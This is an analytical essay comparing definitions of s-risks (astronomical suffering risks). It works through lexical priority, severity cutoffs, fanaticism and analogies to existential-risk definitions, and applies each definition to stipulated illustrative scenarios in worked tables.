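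The alternative, as Ajantaival describes it in *All of Teo Ajantaival's Comments + Replies*, reduces mild discomfort for many people but adds unbearable suffering for others. Such trade-offs are called Archimedean, meaning that enough of a small harm always outweighs a large one. With the intensities assumed here, someone who accepts them should be willing to create up to 1.4 × 10²⁰ lifetimes of torture if that were the only way to spare 10³⁰ people their five minutes of discomfort.

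Critics of lexical priority use small steps in the other direction. They start with the trillion lifetimes of torture and, at each step, make the pain 1% milder and increase its total duration by 3.8%. Many people would say that each step makes things slightly worse. After about 687 steps, the torture has become mild discomfort with a total duration of about 9.5 × 10²⁴ years. If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, the five mild minutes are worse than the torture. Someone who uses fourth-power weights can deny that these steps make things worse, because a 1% reduction in intensity then needs about 4.1% more duration to offset it. But if the duration grows by 5% per step, the argument works again, with about 2.7 × 10³³ people at the end. A defender of lexical priority has to say that at some step no increase in duration, however large, would make up for pain that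 is 1% milder.

### Replies and the critics' answers

One could reply that suffering doesn't come in a smooth series. Ajantaival mentions a division between unbearable suffering and "wholly bearable" discomfort, and there may be a real break where a person would do anything to make the pain stop. If so, some of the small steps don't exist. But someone in such pain would probably beg for relief even if it meant a longer and more intense episode later. That isn't a good exchange on any lexical view, so the begging is poor evidence about which suffering is worse.

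One can also let the weight rise towards infinity as the intensity approaches the threshold. With a threshold of 100, for instance, a weight of x/(1 − x/100) is 100 at intensity 50 and 9,900 at intensity 99. This replaces the sudden break with a steep curve, which fits the feeling that no ordinary number of people makes up for an increase in intensity near the threshold. But at the threshold the weight is infinite, so five minutes of agony count as just as bad as ten. Distinguishing them requires a separate scale for extreme suffering, which reintroduces lexical priority.

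Another reply is that some outcomes can't be compared exactly. According to Fanciullo's *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed that populations whose lives differ in kind are often only imprecisely comparable. Parfit wanted to avoid the conclusion that enough lives barely worth living are better than many excellent ones. Applied to suffering, this would mean that some steps in the series lead to an outcome that is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as bad as the one before, which would break the chain of comparisons. Fanciullo argues that Parfit's view still has objectionable implications.

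Much of the disagreement is about which intuitions to trust. The blog post *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* argues that enough dust specks in people's eyes would be worse than one person's torture. It holds that intuitions about principles are more reliable than intuitions about single cases, because even a correct principle covers so many cases that it should occasionally look wrong. A reader, Ibrahim Dagher, admitted that many of the arguments are a problem but still found the conclusion too counterintuitive to accept. This position isn't obviously unreasonable, because "no amount of slight discomfort is as bad as torture" is also a principle.

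There is a little evidence that many people think this way about extreme suffering. Ajantaival cites a small online survey in which more than 40% of respondents wouldn't accept one minute of it for any number of happy years added to their lives. But respondents were weighing extreme suffering against happiness, not against milder suffering, so someone could refuse that offer and still think that enough headaches are as bad as a minute of torture.

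In *All of Gregory_Lewis's Comments + Replies*, Lewis notes that these repairs seem to create problems elsewhere, and that people who weigh happiness and suffering symmetrically can also use them. If trivial pains never add up to something as bad as torture, trivial pleasures need not add up to something that outweighs it. The Very Repugnant Conclusion would then be an objection to a particular way of adding up welfare, not to weighing happiness and suffering symmetrically.

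Lexical priority for extreme suffering is hardest to accept when probabilities are involved. A commenter on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* asks whether one would prefer ten years of annoying pain to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. Anyone who combines lexical priority with expected values must prefer the ten years. Almost any action might change the chance of extreme suffering by a tiny amount, so milder suffering would almost never affect which action to choose.

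Another commenter there rejects adding up suffering across people, arguing that a trillion dust specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion isolated events that never form one large pain. On this view, Rozas's case fails. But the view is awkward for anyone who wants to speak of s-risks, because the tortures of a trillion people are isolated in the same sense, so the number of victims could no longer make a catastrophe worse.

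Rozas says that every remedy has unpalatable implications, and cites a theorem that the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius published in 2000. It shows that no ranking of populations by welfare can satisfy a short list of conditions that each seem hard to deny, so every way of aggregating welfare has some unwelcome result. Rozas adds that it is far from obvious that the total view has the least bad implications. But the theorem is about rankings, and a definition of s-risks only has to separate the futures that qualify from those that don't. Someone can include a severity floor in the definition without believing that 10³⁰ lifetimes at intensity 99 would be better than a single second of torture.

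## Whether a cutoff is needed and what it should apply to

Any cutoff excludes some harms that are almost as bad as those it includes. Rozas thinks Baumann's cutoff is too high. Hurting a finger tomorrow morning is clearly not an s-risk, and suffering that spreads throughout the galaxy clearly is. Between the two, Rozas finds it hard to say exactly where a possible future becomes an s-risk, and asks whether industrial animal farming was an s-risk that came true. By Baumann's definition it wasn't, because the suffering on farms isn't astronomical. Rozas would prefer a broader definition, under which any future that might involve "substantial amounts of suffering" is an s-risk.

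The vagueness of a high cutoff doesn't favour a low one, because a low cutoff is just as vague. Deciding whether a famine or a worldwide epidemic of migraine is "substantial" is as hard as deciding whether "vastly exceeding" means ten times or a thousand times. Factory farming is a better argument for a low cutoff. Baumann and Daniel both use it to explain what s-risks are like, so a definition that excludes it would be awkward. But one could reply that factory farming already has a name, and that the new term was needed for something without precedent.

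A low cutoff would suit some current usage. *Liam Robins's Quick takes* describes s-risks as things that could cause "widespread future suffering of conscious beings", without mentioning astronomical amounts. But a low cutoff makes the word "risk" odd. While factory farming continues, substantial future suffering is practically certain, so asking how probable an s-risk is would no longer be informative. One would have to ask about particular scenarios instead.

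In a footnote, Rozas also suggests defining suffering risks as possible scenarios that are "highly disvaluable in expectation", for people who think that other things besides suffering are bad in themselves. But this definition doesn't mention suffering, so someone who thinks injustice is bad in itself could call a painless but deeply unjust future a suffering risk. If "in expectation" means badness multiplied by probability, the definition also excludes terrible scenarios that are very unlikely.

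### Enormous harms with tiny probabilities

Rozas also supports a lower bar because of a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If people simply maximise expected value, preventing a bad enough catastrophe can take priority over everything else, however improbable the catastrophe is. Most people find this very hard to accept. Rozas says there is no good alternative to expected value theory yet, but that a less restrictive definition would let people who reject fanaticism work on less severe, more likely s-risks.

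Suppose one catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing 10¹⁵ units of suffering, and another has a 10% chance of causing 100,000. The expected amounts are a million units and 10,000 units, so preventing the improbable catastrophe has a hundred times the expected value. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would work on the more likely one instead. That person would be working on an s-risk if the cutoff were 50,000 units, but not if it were a million.

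The lower cutoff changes only what the term covers. The smaller, likelier catastrophe was just as worth preventing before, and people who accept expected values still have more reason to work on the larger, less likely one. The lower cutoff could still help in practice if people who care about suffering look for projects under the heading "s-risks" and would otherwise never come across the smaller catastrophe.

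Fanaticism is also less of a problem if s-risks aren't extremely improbable. According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability that s-risks will occur at one in a thousand or more, and people routinely insure themselves against dangers about that likely. DiGiovanni grants that nobody has made a case for s-risks being highly probable, but thinks they might be probable enough to matter even on views that disregard tiny probabilities. The probability of a single scenario, or of one person's work making the difference, can be much lower than the probability of s-risks as a whole.

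### Harms just below the line

The forum question about what to call suffering that isn't astronomical shows how a high cutoff can distract writers from their subject. Leighton, who asked it, wanted to write about something that might cause "some undefined amount of suffering that is worth consideration", and later regretted the time spent working out whether it was an s-risk. Leighton complained that "existential" conveys how bad an outcome is, while "suffering" could refer to any amount. A writer can call a meteor a "catastrophic risk" if it might cause widespread destruction and an "existential risk" if it might cause extinction, but Leighton knew a term for the factory farming of aliens only if the suffering would be astronomical.

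The researcher who replied also knew of no standard term for the smaller version. The suggested name, "catastrophic suffering risk", sounds milder than "s-risk" only to people who associate "s-risk" with "x-risk", the usual abbreviation for existential risk.

The researcher also thought that exactly where the cutoff falls matters little. Suffering has no sharp break comparable to the point where a disaster becomes so severe that humanity can never recover, so a risk just below the cutoff deserves the same treatment as one just above it. If the cutoff is 1,000 units of suffering, for example, events of 999 and 1,001 units differ by only 0.2%, and the smaller one deserves more effort if it is even slightly more probable or easier to prevent.

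This is convincing about s-risks, but the contrast with existential risk is less sharp than it sounds. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, agree that nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe or learn from the experience. However, Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, criticise Parfit's claim that extinction would be vastly worse than a disaster that killed 99% of people, because it assumes that the survivors would soon rebuild. Suppose that humanity's future is worth 100 units, that extinction would lose all of them, and that the surviving 1% have a 40% chance of never recovering, which would lose almost all of them. The expected loss from the disaster is then about 40 units, which is less than the loss from extinction but of the same order.

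Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, sees little reason to sort disasters into recoverable and unrecoverable ones, because every setback, even one as small as the 2008 financial crisis, carries some probability of premature extinction. Extinction is still a sharp boundary, since a species either has living members or doesn't. But existential catastrophes also include permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, and the line between these and lesser disasters is blurry, much as it is for s-risks.

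### Cutoffs for global catastrophes

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk faced the same choice. Bostrom and Cirkovic use the term loosely for risks of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They would count a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe, but not one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake. They leave the definition vague between these points and see no need for a precise cutoff "at this stage".

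Other researchers set the cutoff as a share of the population. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, set the minimum at the death of 10% of humanity, and Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016), in *Resetting the frame*, use the same figure or severe damage on a similar scale. Baum and Barrett mention that Atkinson proposed at least a quarter in 1999. With eight billion people alive, these cutoffs are 800 million and two billion deaths, or 80 and 200 times the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic say would clearly qualify. Bostrom and Cirkovic list the 1918 influenza pandemic as a past global catastrophe, but it killed an estimated 3–6% of the world's population, less than the 10% cutoff.

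Readers also tend to turn a vague boundary into a number. Baum (2009), in a review of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, reports their definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, the upper end of the range they had left open. Baum and Barrett later report a minimum somewhere between 10⁴ and 10⁷ deaths. People study pandemics and nuclear war even though researchers still haven't settled on a definition of global catastrophic risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on extinction, notes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition".

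Absolute cutoffs for catastrophes share some difficulties with the historical benchmark for s-risks. Arepo notes that the world economy grew to about 2.5 times its size in twenty years, so a loss of $10 trillion around 2000 would have been proportionally 2.5 times as large as the same loss in 2022. It is also unclear how long a catastrophe can last. Many disasters that exceeded the cutoff lasted for years or decades, and Bostrom and Cirkovic admit that their list depends on how one separates and classifies misfortunes.

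Baum and Barrett call the numerical thresholds "arbitrary" because there is no deeper reason for concern to begin at those numbers. They find a definition that Baum and Handoh proposed in 2014 more meaningful: an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. One could similarly define s-risks by the point at which nobody can stop the suffering any longer. That would give s-risks a threshold comparable to extinction. But the definition would still need a minimum size, because otherwise it would include the case of a single person whom nobody could ever release from misery.

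### Choices that carry over from existential catastrophe

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys definitions of the term and prefers "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". The fraction compares the value lost with the loss from immediate, painless extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for a "large fraction" but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and considers the vagueness desirable because the concept is vague. The same defence could also apply to "vastly" and "significant" in definitions of s-risks.

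The requirement of permanence suits existential catastrophes better than s-risks. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and has them tortured for their whole lives. They outnumber everyone we expect to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as large as in human extinction. Greaves would still consider excluding this case from existential catastrophes, because in all the realistic cases the future stays worse. Excluding it from s-risks would be perverse, since few imaginable events contain more suffering. The LessWrong entry would nevertheless exclude it, because the entry's definition places the suffering in the far future.

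Greaves also asks whether a definition should depend on an event's actual results or its expected ones. Helping somebody across a road might change who meets whom and which children are born, and so lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. If actual results count, helping that person would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this implication arguably a little strange but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the result and leaving the person at the kerb might equally have led to disaster. Most definitions of s-risks also refer to actual suffering, so helping the person could count as an s-risk that came true. A definition based on expected results avoids this, but a cruel regime could then qualify even if rebels unexpectedly overthrew it within a week.

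The words "bring about" cause problems in both fields. Suppose a dictatorship already rules the world, and people see a 10% chance that nobody can ever overthrow it. It would cause a million units of suffering if so and almost none otherwise, so they expect about 100,000 units. If they find proof that the regime is permanent, the expected suffering rises to a million units, although finding the proof hurts nobody. A definition based only on the rise in expected suffering would class the discovery as an s-risk. Greaves avoids the corresponding result for existential catastrophe with an operation called counterfactual imaging. For each possibility in which the event doesn't happen, it moves the probability to what would have followed if the event had happened. Under this approach, the discovery brings about no suffering, because finding proof wouldn't have made the regime more permanent.

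A relative threshold also needs a choice of probabilities. If these are a person's own degrees of belief, a bad day that makes them more pessimistic raises the suffering they expect, so some events stop being s-risks. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, those the available evidence supports. Everyone with the same evidence would then have the same cutoff, at least if the evidence supports only one set of probabilities. If they disagreed about what it is, at least one of them would be mistaken.

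Another choice is whether the definition should be purely descriptive, like one in terms of extinction, or include value judgements, like one in terms of lost value. Greaves sees no clear advantage to either kind for discussions between people with different values, because they will disagree either about which events qualify or about how bad the qualifying events are. Arepo is more worried about value judgements, and thinks people who speak of a "suffering catastrophe" should state the ethical view they assume, since on a sufficiently negative view even a nearly perfect universe would be bad. With a descriptive cutoff, people can classify a future without stating their ethical view, but they still need to state it when deciding what to do about that future.

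### Single events and whole futures

A cutoff can apply to a single event or to everything that happens in a future. Suppose Earth's past contains 1 unit of suffering and the cutoff is 100 units. Suppose also that a future civilisation has 1,000 companies whose digital workers suffer, spread evenly over 50 planets and four industries. Each company causes half a unit of suffering over its lifetime.

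| What counts as one event | Number of events | Suffering in each | Reaches the cutoff of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's operations | 1,000 | 0.5 | No |
| All companies on one planet | 50 | 10 | No |
| All companies in one industry | 4 | 125 | Yes |
| All companies together | 1 | 500 | Yes |

The workers suffer the same amount in every row, but whether there is an s-risk depends on how one counts, as it did with the thousand successive dictatorships.

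Relative thresholds are more vulnerable to this problem than absolute ones. If people were certain that the companies would exist and would cause all future suffering, each company would account for 0.1% of the expected total, even if every company caused a trillion times as much suffering. With a threshold of 5%, no company could be an s-risk, however terrible the future as a whole. Under the historical benchmark, each company would qualify on its own once it caused 100 units.

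One could try to find the natural boundaries of an event. DiGiovanni describes the rise of factory farming as "one discrete event", although it consisted of decisions by many farmers, companies and governments over several decades. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* refers to "an event or process". This wording makes it easier to group the thousand companies together but doesn't specify where one process ends and another begins.

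Greaves finds it natural to use a fairly demanding notion of an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but humanity's never founding one would not. On this view, a law that denied digital workers any protection could be an s-risk, since it would be an event that led to all 500 units. If the legislature merely neglected to protect them, the suffering would be the same, but no event would have led to it. This notion suits s-risks poorly because, as Baumann argues, they could well come from indifference.

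Applying the cutoff to the whole future avoids these problems, because the total is 500 units however one divides it. But classifying a future as an s-risk is then less useful for deciding what to prevent. An event that adds 2 units to a future that already contains 99 turns it into an s-risk, while an event that adds 90 units to a future with 5 doesn't. Someone who cared only about keeping futures below the cutoff would prevent the smaller event and ignore the larger one.

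DiGiovanni suggests a way to connect the two. One premise of the case for working on s-risks is that a relatively small set of factors accounts for large fractions of expected future suffering, and that people today can influence these factors. If this is false, DiGiovanni writes, we shouldn't expect to find single, preventable events responsible for cosmically significant amounts of severe suffering. DiGiovanni compares this to mental illness. If most cases have no common root, someone who wants to help may have to choose among separate treatments for many different illnesses.

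A factor can be a lasting condition rather than an event, such as the lack of legal protection shared by all thousand companies in the example. A law that reduced the suffering in each company by 80% would prevent 400 units, whereas closing one company would prevent half a unit. If the companies mistreated their workers for a thousand unrelated reasons, there might be no such law, and the future would be just as bad but much harder to improve. So if DiGiovanni's premise is true, people can apply the cutoff to whole futures and then look for the factors behind the worst of them. If it is false, a future full of suffering might contain no s-risks under a definition based on events.

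### What a definition is for

How exact a definition has to be depends on its use. A term that only names a concern does not need a cutoff. Robins proposes "o-risk" for the danger that the long-term future turns out okay but much worse than it could have been, and readers can understand the worry without knowing how much worse. Gloor's description of his definition as a "pointer" fits this use. Bostrom and Cirkovic justify their field by what its risks have in common rather than by a number of deaths. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot and other particles, so it makes sense to study them together. By the same reasoning, factory farming belongs with s-risks if similar indifference could cause both, even though it causes far less suffering.

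Sorting cases is more demanding. A fund that supports only work on s-risks has to decide which applications qualify, and two staff members should reach the same decision. They need a rule for what counts as one event, and will probably prefer a cutoff that doesn't change with each person's forecasts or values. The exact position of the cutoff matters less, provided that the fund can make exceptions for harms just below it.

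A cutoff adds nothing to priority-setting if one has estimated how much suffering one can prevent, how probable it is and how much the work would cost, and it can even mislead. Arepo would use separate categories for things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, but not for things that differ mainly in size, such as mountains and hills. Arepo argues that treating catastrophes as a category encourages people to assume that larger disasters are more likely to do lasting harm before anyone has shown this. Still, people rarely have good estimates for every option, and a rough category can help them decide where to look first.

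Stating a probability requires the most precision. Someone who says there is a 5% chance of an s-risk has to specify an amount of suffering, a period, and whether the amount refers to one event or to the whole future. Whole futures are easier to use, because separate events can overlap, so one can't simply add their probabilities. A forecaster could also avoid choosing a single cutoff by giving the probability of exceeding each of several amounts, for example 60% for more suffering than in Earth's past, 20% for a hundred times as much and 2% for a million times as much. Two people who agreed on all three figures could report the probability of an s-risk as 60% and 2% if they each used a different single cutoff.

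## Which scenarios qualify under each definition

The comparison below applies several definitions to the same set of cases to show how much the choice of definition affects which scenarios qualify. All the numbers are round figures chosen to make the differences easy to see, not measurements or forecasts.

From here on, B is a unit that stands for all suffering on Earth so far. Suppose that humans account for 0.4 B, farmed animals since 1970 for 0.2 B, and wild animals for the remaining 0.4 B. This gives a year of a wild animal's life very little weight, as it must if DiGiovanni is right that factory farming caused a large fraction of all past suffering. The five definitions are:

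1. Historical: the scenario contains at least 1,000 B of severe suffering.
2. Relative: its total suffering S is at least 5% of expected future suffering X. With X at 10⁷ B, the cutoff is 500,000 B. (This uses S/X, the reading of "significant" that fits the published wording best.)
3. Combined: the scenario meets both of these conditions.
4. Net-negative: its suffering exceeds its happiness at an exchange rate of 1.
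5. Substantial: it contains what Rozas calls "substantial amounts of suffering", with no figure attached.

The first scenario is factory farming to date. The next five are whole futures, and at most one of them can happen. In one, a cruel regime keeps ten billion people on Earth in misery for a million years. That is 5,000 times the human total so far, or 2,000 B. In another, humanity settles 10,000 duplicates of Earth, and each comes to contain as much suffering as Earth has had so far.

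DiGiovanni describes a future in which settlers seed other planets with wildlife and leave the animals to predation and disease. The incentives to create biological life may be weak by then, but people who value untouched nature might still think it worth doing. A probability of 0.2% seems suitably low for this future. DiGiovanni also discusses digital workers, and thinks their suffering is unlikely by default if designers can easily build minds that suffer little or not at all. If such minds are hard to build, some employers may have too little reason to make the effort. In the version used here, 20% of a digital civilisation does the work and is unhappy, and the probability is 1%. In the fifth future, the inhabitants of a galaxy are happy, but all have some mild discomfort.

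| Scenario | Probability | Suffering (S) | Severe part | Happiness | Contribution to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming to date | Has happened | 0.2 B | 0.2 B | 0.3 B | 0 |
| Cruel regime on Earth | 2% | 2,000 B | 1,500 B | 200 B | 40 B |
| 10,000 duplicate Earths | 10% | 10⁴ B | 4,000 B | 1.5 × 10⁴ B | 1,000 B |
| Wildlife on a billion planets | 0.2% | 10⁹ B | 4 × 10⁸ B | 5 × 10⁸ B | 2 × 10⁶ B |
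| Unhappy digital workers | 1% | 10⁸ B | 5 × 10⁷ B | 4 × 10⁸ B | 10⁶ B |
| Mild discomfort across a galaxy | 5% | 2 × 10⁷ B | 0 | 10¹⁴ B | 10⁶ B |
| All other futures | 81.8% | 7.3 × 10⁶ B on average | Unspecified | Unspecified | 6 × 10⁶ B |

The contributions add up to 10⁷ B, as they should. More than half of the total deliberately comes from futures not on the list, because many s-risks may be unforeseen.

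The last scenario needs a different X. People are sure the future will be painless, except for a 10% chance that somebody imprisons 10,000 people in terrible conditions for five years. That would be 50,000 years of suffering, or about 10⁻⁸ B, in a future with 1,000 B of happiness. At a 10% chance, expected future suffering is 10⁻⁹ B.

| Scenario | Historical | Relative (S/X) | Combined | Net-negative | Substantial |
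|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming to date | No | No (0.000002%) | No | No | Yes |
| Cruel regime on Earth | Yes | No (0.02%) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 duplicate Earths | Yes | No (0.1%) | No | No | Yes |
| Wildlife on a billion planets | Yes | Yes (100 times) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unhappy digital workers | Yes | Yes (10 times) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mild discomfort across a galaxy | No | Yes (2 times) | No | No | Yes |
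| Modest atrocity, X reset | No | Yes (10 times) | No | No | Unclear |

Only the wildlife scenario qualifies in every column. Four scenarios qualify under the historical definition and four under the relative definition, but only two qualify under both.

### Where the columns disagree

Factory farming to date fails the historical test whatever weight one gives to chickens, because it is part of B and so can't exceed B. It also falls far below 5% of X. The net-negative test is meant for whole futures, so applying it to factory farming requires choosing what to weigh the farms against. The table weighs them against the happiness of everyone else alive in the same decades. On their own, the farms would be net-negative.

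The cruel regime causes far more suffering than has occurred in Earth's past, and ten times as much suffering as happiness. It still fails the relative test because X depends almost entirely on futures in which civilisation spreads through space. This is awkward for the relative definition, because Baumann's first example when asked about s-risks in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering* was a malevolent dictator who sets up a permanent regime spanning the Earth.

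The duplicate Earths pass the historical test because there are so many of them. Together they have the same mixture of good and bad as one Earth, which is stipulated to be slightly good overall, so they fail the net-negative test.

The definitions disagree about the digital workers scenario because they differ on whether happiness can offset suffering. This future has four happy citizens for each miserable worker, so it is not net-negative, even though the workers suffer a hundred million times as much as all the creatures in Earth's history combined.

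The galaxy with mild discomfort contains no severe suffering, so the historical and combined definitions exclude it. The relative definition sets no minimum severity, so it includes this scenario. Rozas used a similar case to criticise definitions that count total suffering. Unless "substantial" refers to how badly individual lives go, the criticism also applies to Rozas's own definition, because a vast total of mild discomfort is a "substantial" amount.

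The atrocity passes the relative test only because people expected almost no suffering. Whether it is substantial depends on what it is compared with. Keeping ten thousand prisoners in misery for five years would be a grave crime by any ordinary standard, but it would involve far less suffering than any other scenario in the table.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows where each verdict changes. A scenario meets the historical test if the multiplier is no higher than the figure in the second column, and the relative test if X is no higher than the figure in the third. It becomes net-negative if the exchange rate is above the figure in the fourth.

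| Scenario | Highest multiplier | Highest X | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory farming to date | 0.2 | 4 B | 1.5 |
| Cruel regime on Earth | 1,500 | 4 × 10⁴ B | 0.1 |
| 10,000 duplicate Earths | 4,000 | 2 × 10⁵ B | 1.5 |
| Wildlife on a billion planets | 4 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ B | 0.5 |
| Unhappy digital workers | 5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁹ B | 4 |
| Mild discomfort across a galaxy | Never qualifies | 4 × 10⁸ B | 5 million |
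| Modest atrocity | 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ B | 10¹¹ |

Raising the historical multiplier from 1,000 to 10,000 removes the regime and the duplicate Earths, so the historical column then matches the combined one. Lowering the multiplier to 10 changes nothing, but only because the list has no scenario between 0.2 B and 1,500 B. A regime that lasted 10,000 years instead of a million would cause 20 B of suffering and qualify at a multiplier of 10 but not at 1,000.

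Baumann (2020) defends a low bar of this kind in a footnote to *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, writing that the scenarios needn't be very extreme, as long as they are plausible and, in expectation, significantly worse than something like wild animal suffering on Earth. With wild animal suffering at 0.4 B, a threshold of ten times that amount would be 4 B, so even the 10,000-year regime would qualify easily. Baumann adds in another footnote that a future confined to Earth could also contain vast numbers of sentient beings.

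Without the word "severe", the mild discomfort scenario would qualify under both the historical and the combined definition. Including it also makes the result for the duplicate Earths depend on how much of their suffering is severe. The table assumes 40%, but at 5% only 500 B would count, and the duplicate Earths would not qualify.

Replacing the 5% in the relative definition with any figure above 0.1% and up to 200% gives the same column. The forecast behind X matters much more. Suppose that people come to assign a 0.1% chance to a future with 10¹³ B of suffering, in place of some unlisted futures. X rises to about 10¹⁰ B, and the digital workers and the mild discomfort both stop qualifying. Wildlife on a billion planets still qualifies, at about 10% of X. In the atrocity case, a one-in-a-million chance of 1 B of additional suffering is enough to change whether it qualifies.

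X would fall to about 10⁵ B if the probabilities of the wildlife, digital-worker and mild-discomfort futures were a hundred times lower and the unlisted futures contributed a hundredth as much. The duplicate Earths would then pass both the relative and the combined test, at about 10% of X, but the regime would still fail.

The exchange rate affects only the net-negative column. Participants in the survey by Caviola and colleagues wanted about three happy people for each unhappy one. At that rate, factory farming and the duplicate Earths become net-negative. The digital workers become net-negative at any rate above 4. For somebody who thinks happiness matters more than twice as much as suffering, even the wildlife scenario is no longer net-negative.

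### One forecast, several probabilities

At most one of the five futures can happen, so their probabilities can be added. Excluding unlisted futures, the chance of an s-risk is 13.2% under the historical definition, 6.2% under the relative one and 1.2% under the combined one. It is 2.2% for a net-negative future and 18.2% for substantial suffering. The highest figure is about fifteen times the lowest, although all five come from the same forecast.

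A small change within a definition can matter just as much. Using a historical multiplier of 10,000 lowers the first figure from 13.2% to 1.2%. Using an exchange rate of 3 raises the chance of a net-negative future from 2.2% to 12.2%, because the duplicate Earths then count as net-negative.

The probability of an s-risk under the relative definition can rise even when the outlook improves. In the example where the largest futures become much less likely and X falls to 10⁵ B, the probability drops slightly under the historical definition, to 12.0%, but rises from 6.2% to about 10.1% under the relative definition and from 1.2% to 10.0% under the combined one. Both increases occur because the duplicate Earths have become significant by comparison. Someone tracking the probability of a relative s-risk over time could therefore think the outlook had worsened.

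### What the published claims refer to

80,000 Hours says the likelihood of suffering risks depends largely on how they are defined. It considers it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, and possible that it will contain vastly more than Earth has seen so far, especially if there are many more individuals with varied lives. It guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction.

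The outcome that 80,000 Hours considers possible fits the historical definition, and the one it considers very unlikely resembles the net-negative definition. A reader could easily confuse them, because the summary at the top of the same page defines s-risks by comparison with Earth's past. That reader might apply the "very low" guess to the historical definition, which 80,000 Hours doesn't do. One of its reasons for optimism, that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering, is also a better argument against net-negative futures, because a civilisation can successfully pursue happiness for most of its members and still have more misery than Earth ever had.

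Sotala and Gloor appear to disagree with this guess, since they argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction. But they use the historical definition, which includes the word "severe", so both claims could be true. They also distinguish astronomical suffering from outcomes in which the unhappy outnumber the happy, and they discuss an argument that affects the two quite differently.

Carl Shulman argues that advanced civilisations might devote some of their resources to matter arranged to produce as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. If the two are equally efficient, even a weak preference for pleasure would shift the total towards happiness. Suppose a civilisation uses 1% of a galaxy's resources for such pleasure and 0.1% for such suffering, perhaps because one faction uses the suffering to extort concessions from another. Happiness from these sources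 exceeds suffering ten to one, so the future is unlikely to be net-negative at an exchange rate of 1. But a thousandth of the galaxy's resources would be producing only suffering. Sotala and Gloor recognise that the possibility of such matter therefore makes astronomical suffering more likely, even though it makes net suffering less likely.

Other arguments in Sotala and Gloor's paper do support a risk of net suffering. They cite Bostrom's worry that competition between digital minds could favour anxious or unhappy workers if these turned out to be the most productive. If most minds were such workers, most minds would be unhappy. Robin Hanson expects digital workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that this depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being. They also imagine online games whose sentient characters exist to be hurt and could greatly outnumber the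 players. These arguments explain how such futures could come about, but not whether they are about as likely as extinction, and the paper doesn't calculate either probability.

In the 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel similarly said that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. This claim also relies on the historical definition, since it predates the revised one. Daniel argued that s-risks require only artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, which people already have independent reasons to expect. S-risks could occur without anyone being cruel. The first sentient programs might be unable to tell anyone that they suffer, an AI might run simulations that suffer because they are useful to it, and conflicts can cause suffering that neither side values.

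Daniel's argument makes it hard to dismiss s-risks as fantasy, but most of its examples require sentient machines, whereas extinction through AI doesn't. Daniel notes that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle. Baumann says on the podcast that this isn't the main question, because people may never do something that is possible in principle, such as building cities under water. Baumann thought it rather unlikely that AI systems would be sentient within 20 or 30 years if progress continued as before, and declined to predict whether they ever would be.

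How much doubt about whether digital minds are possible matters depends on the definition. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, the dangers from animal farming and authoritarian rule would remain even if digital minds were proved impossible.

Under the stipulated probabilities, removing the digital workers lowers the chance of an s-risk from 13.2% to 12.2% under the historical definition and from 1.2% to 0.2% under the combined one, so it eliminates most of the risk only under the combined definition. The Center for Reducing Suffering has the historical comparison in mind, since it describes suffering far beyond anything known from history. It gives no figure and concludes only that the probability isn't low enough to neglect.

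DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. This does not necessarily contradict Daniel's claim, because it concerns only the worst cases and DiGiovanni uses the relative definition. In the stipulated forecast, the worst listed future has a probability of 0.2%, while relative s-risks as a whole have 6.2%. Somebody who put extinction at 5% could therefore accept DiGiovanni's statement and still think some s-risk more likely than extinction. DiGiovanni's general reasons for expecting a low probability are that there is no direct evidence of such catastrophes and that most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. The second reason is weaker when the suffering is a side effect of those other goals.

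The only number for s-risks in these works is a lower bound of 0.001 on their probability, which Rozas attributes to Baumann's 2022 book. This bound is compatible with almost everything discussed above, including a probability close to that of extinction. It relies on the historical definition, which Knutsson quotes from the book. Rozas's paraphrase omits the word "severe". In the stipulated forecast, that omission would raise the probability from 13.2% to 18.2%, because the mild discomfort would count.

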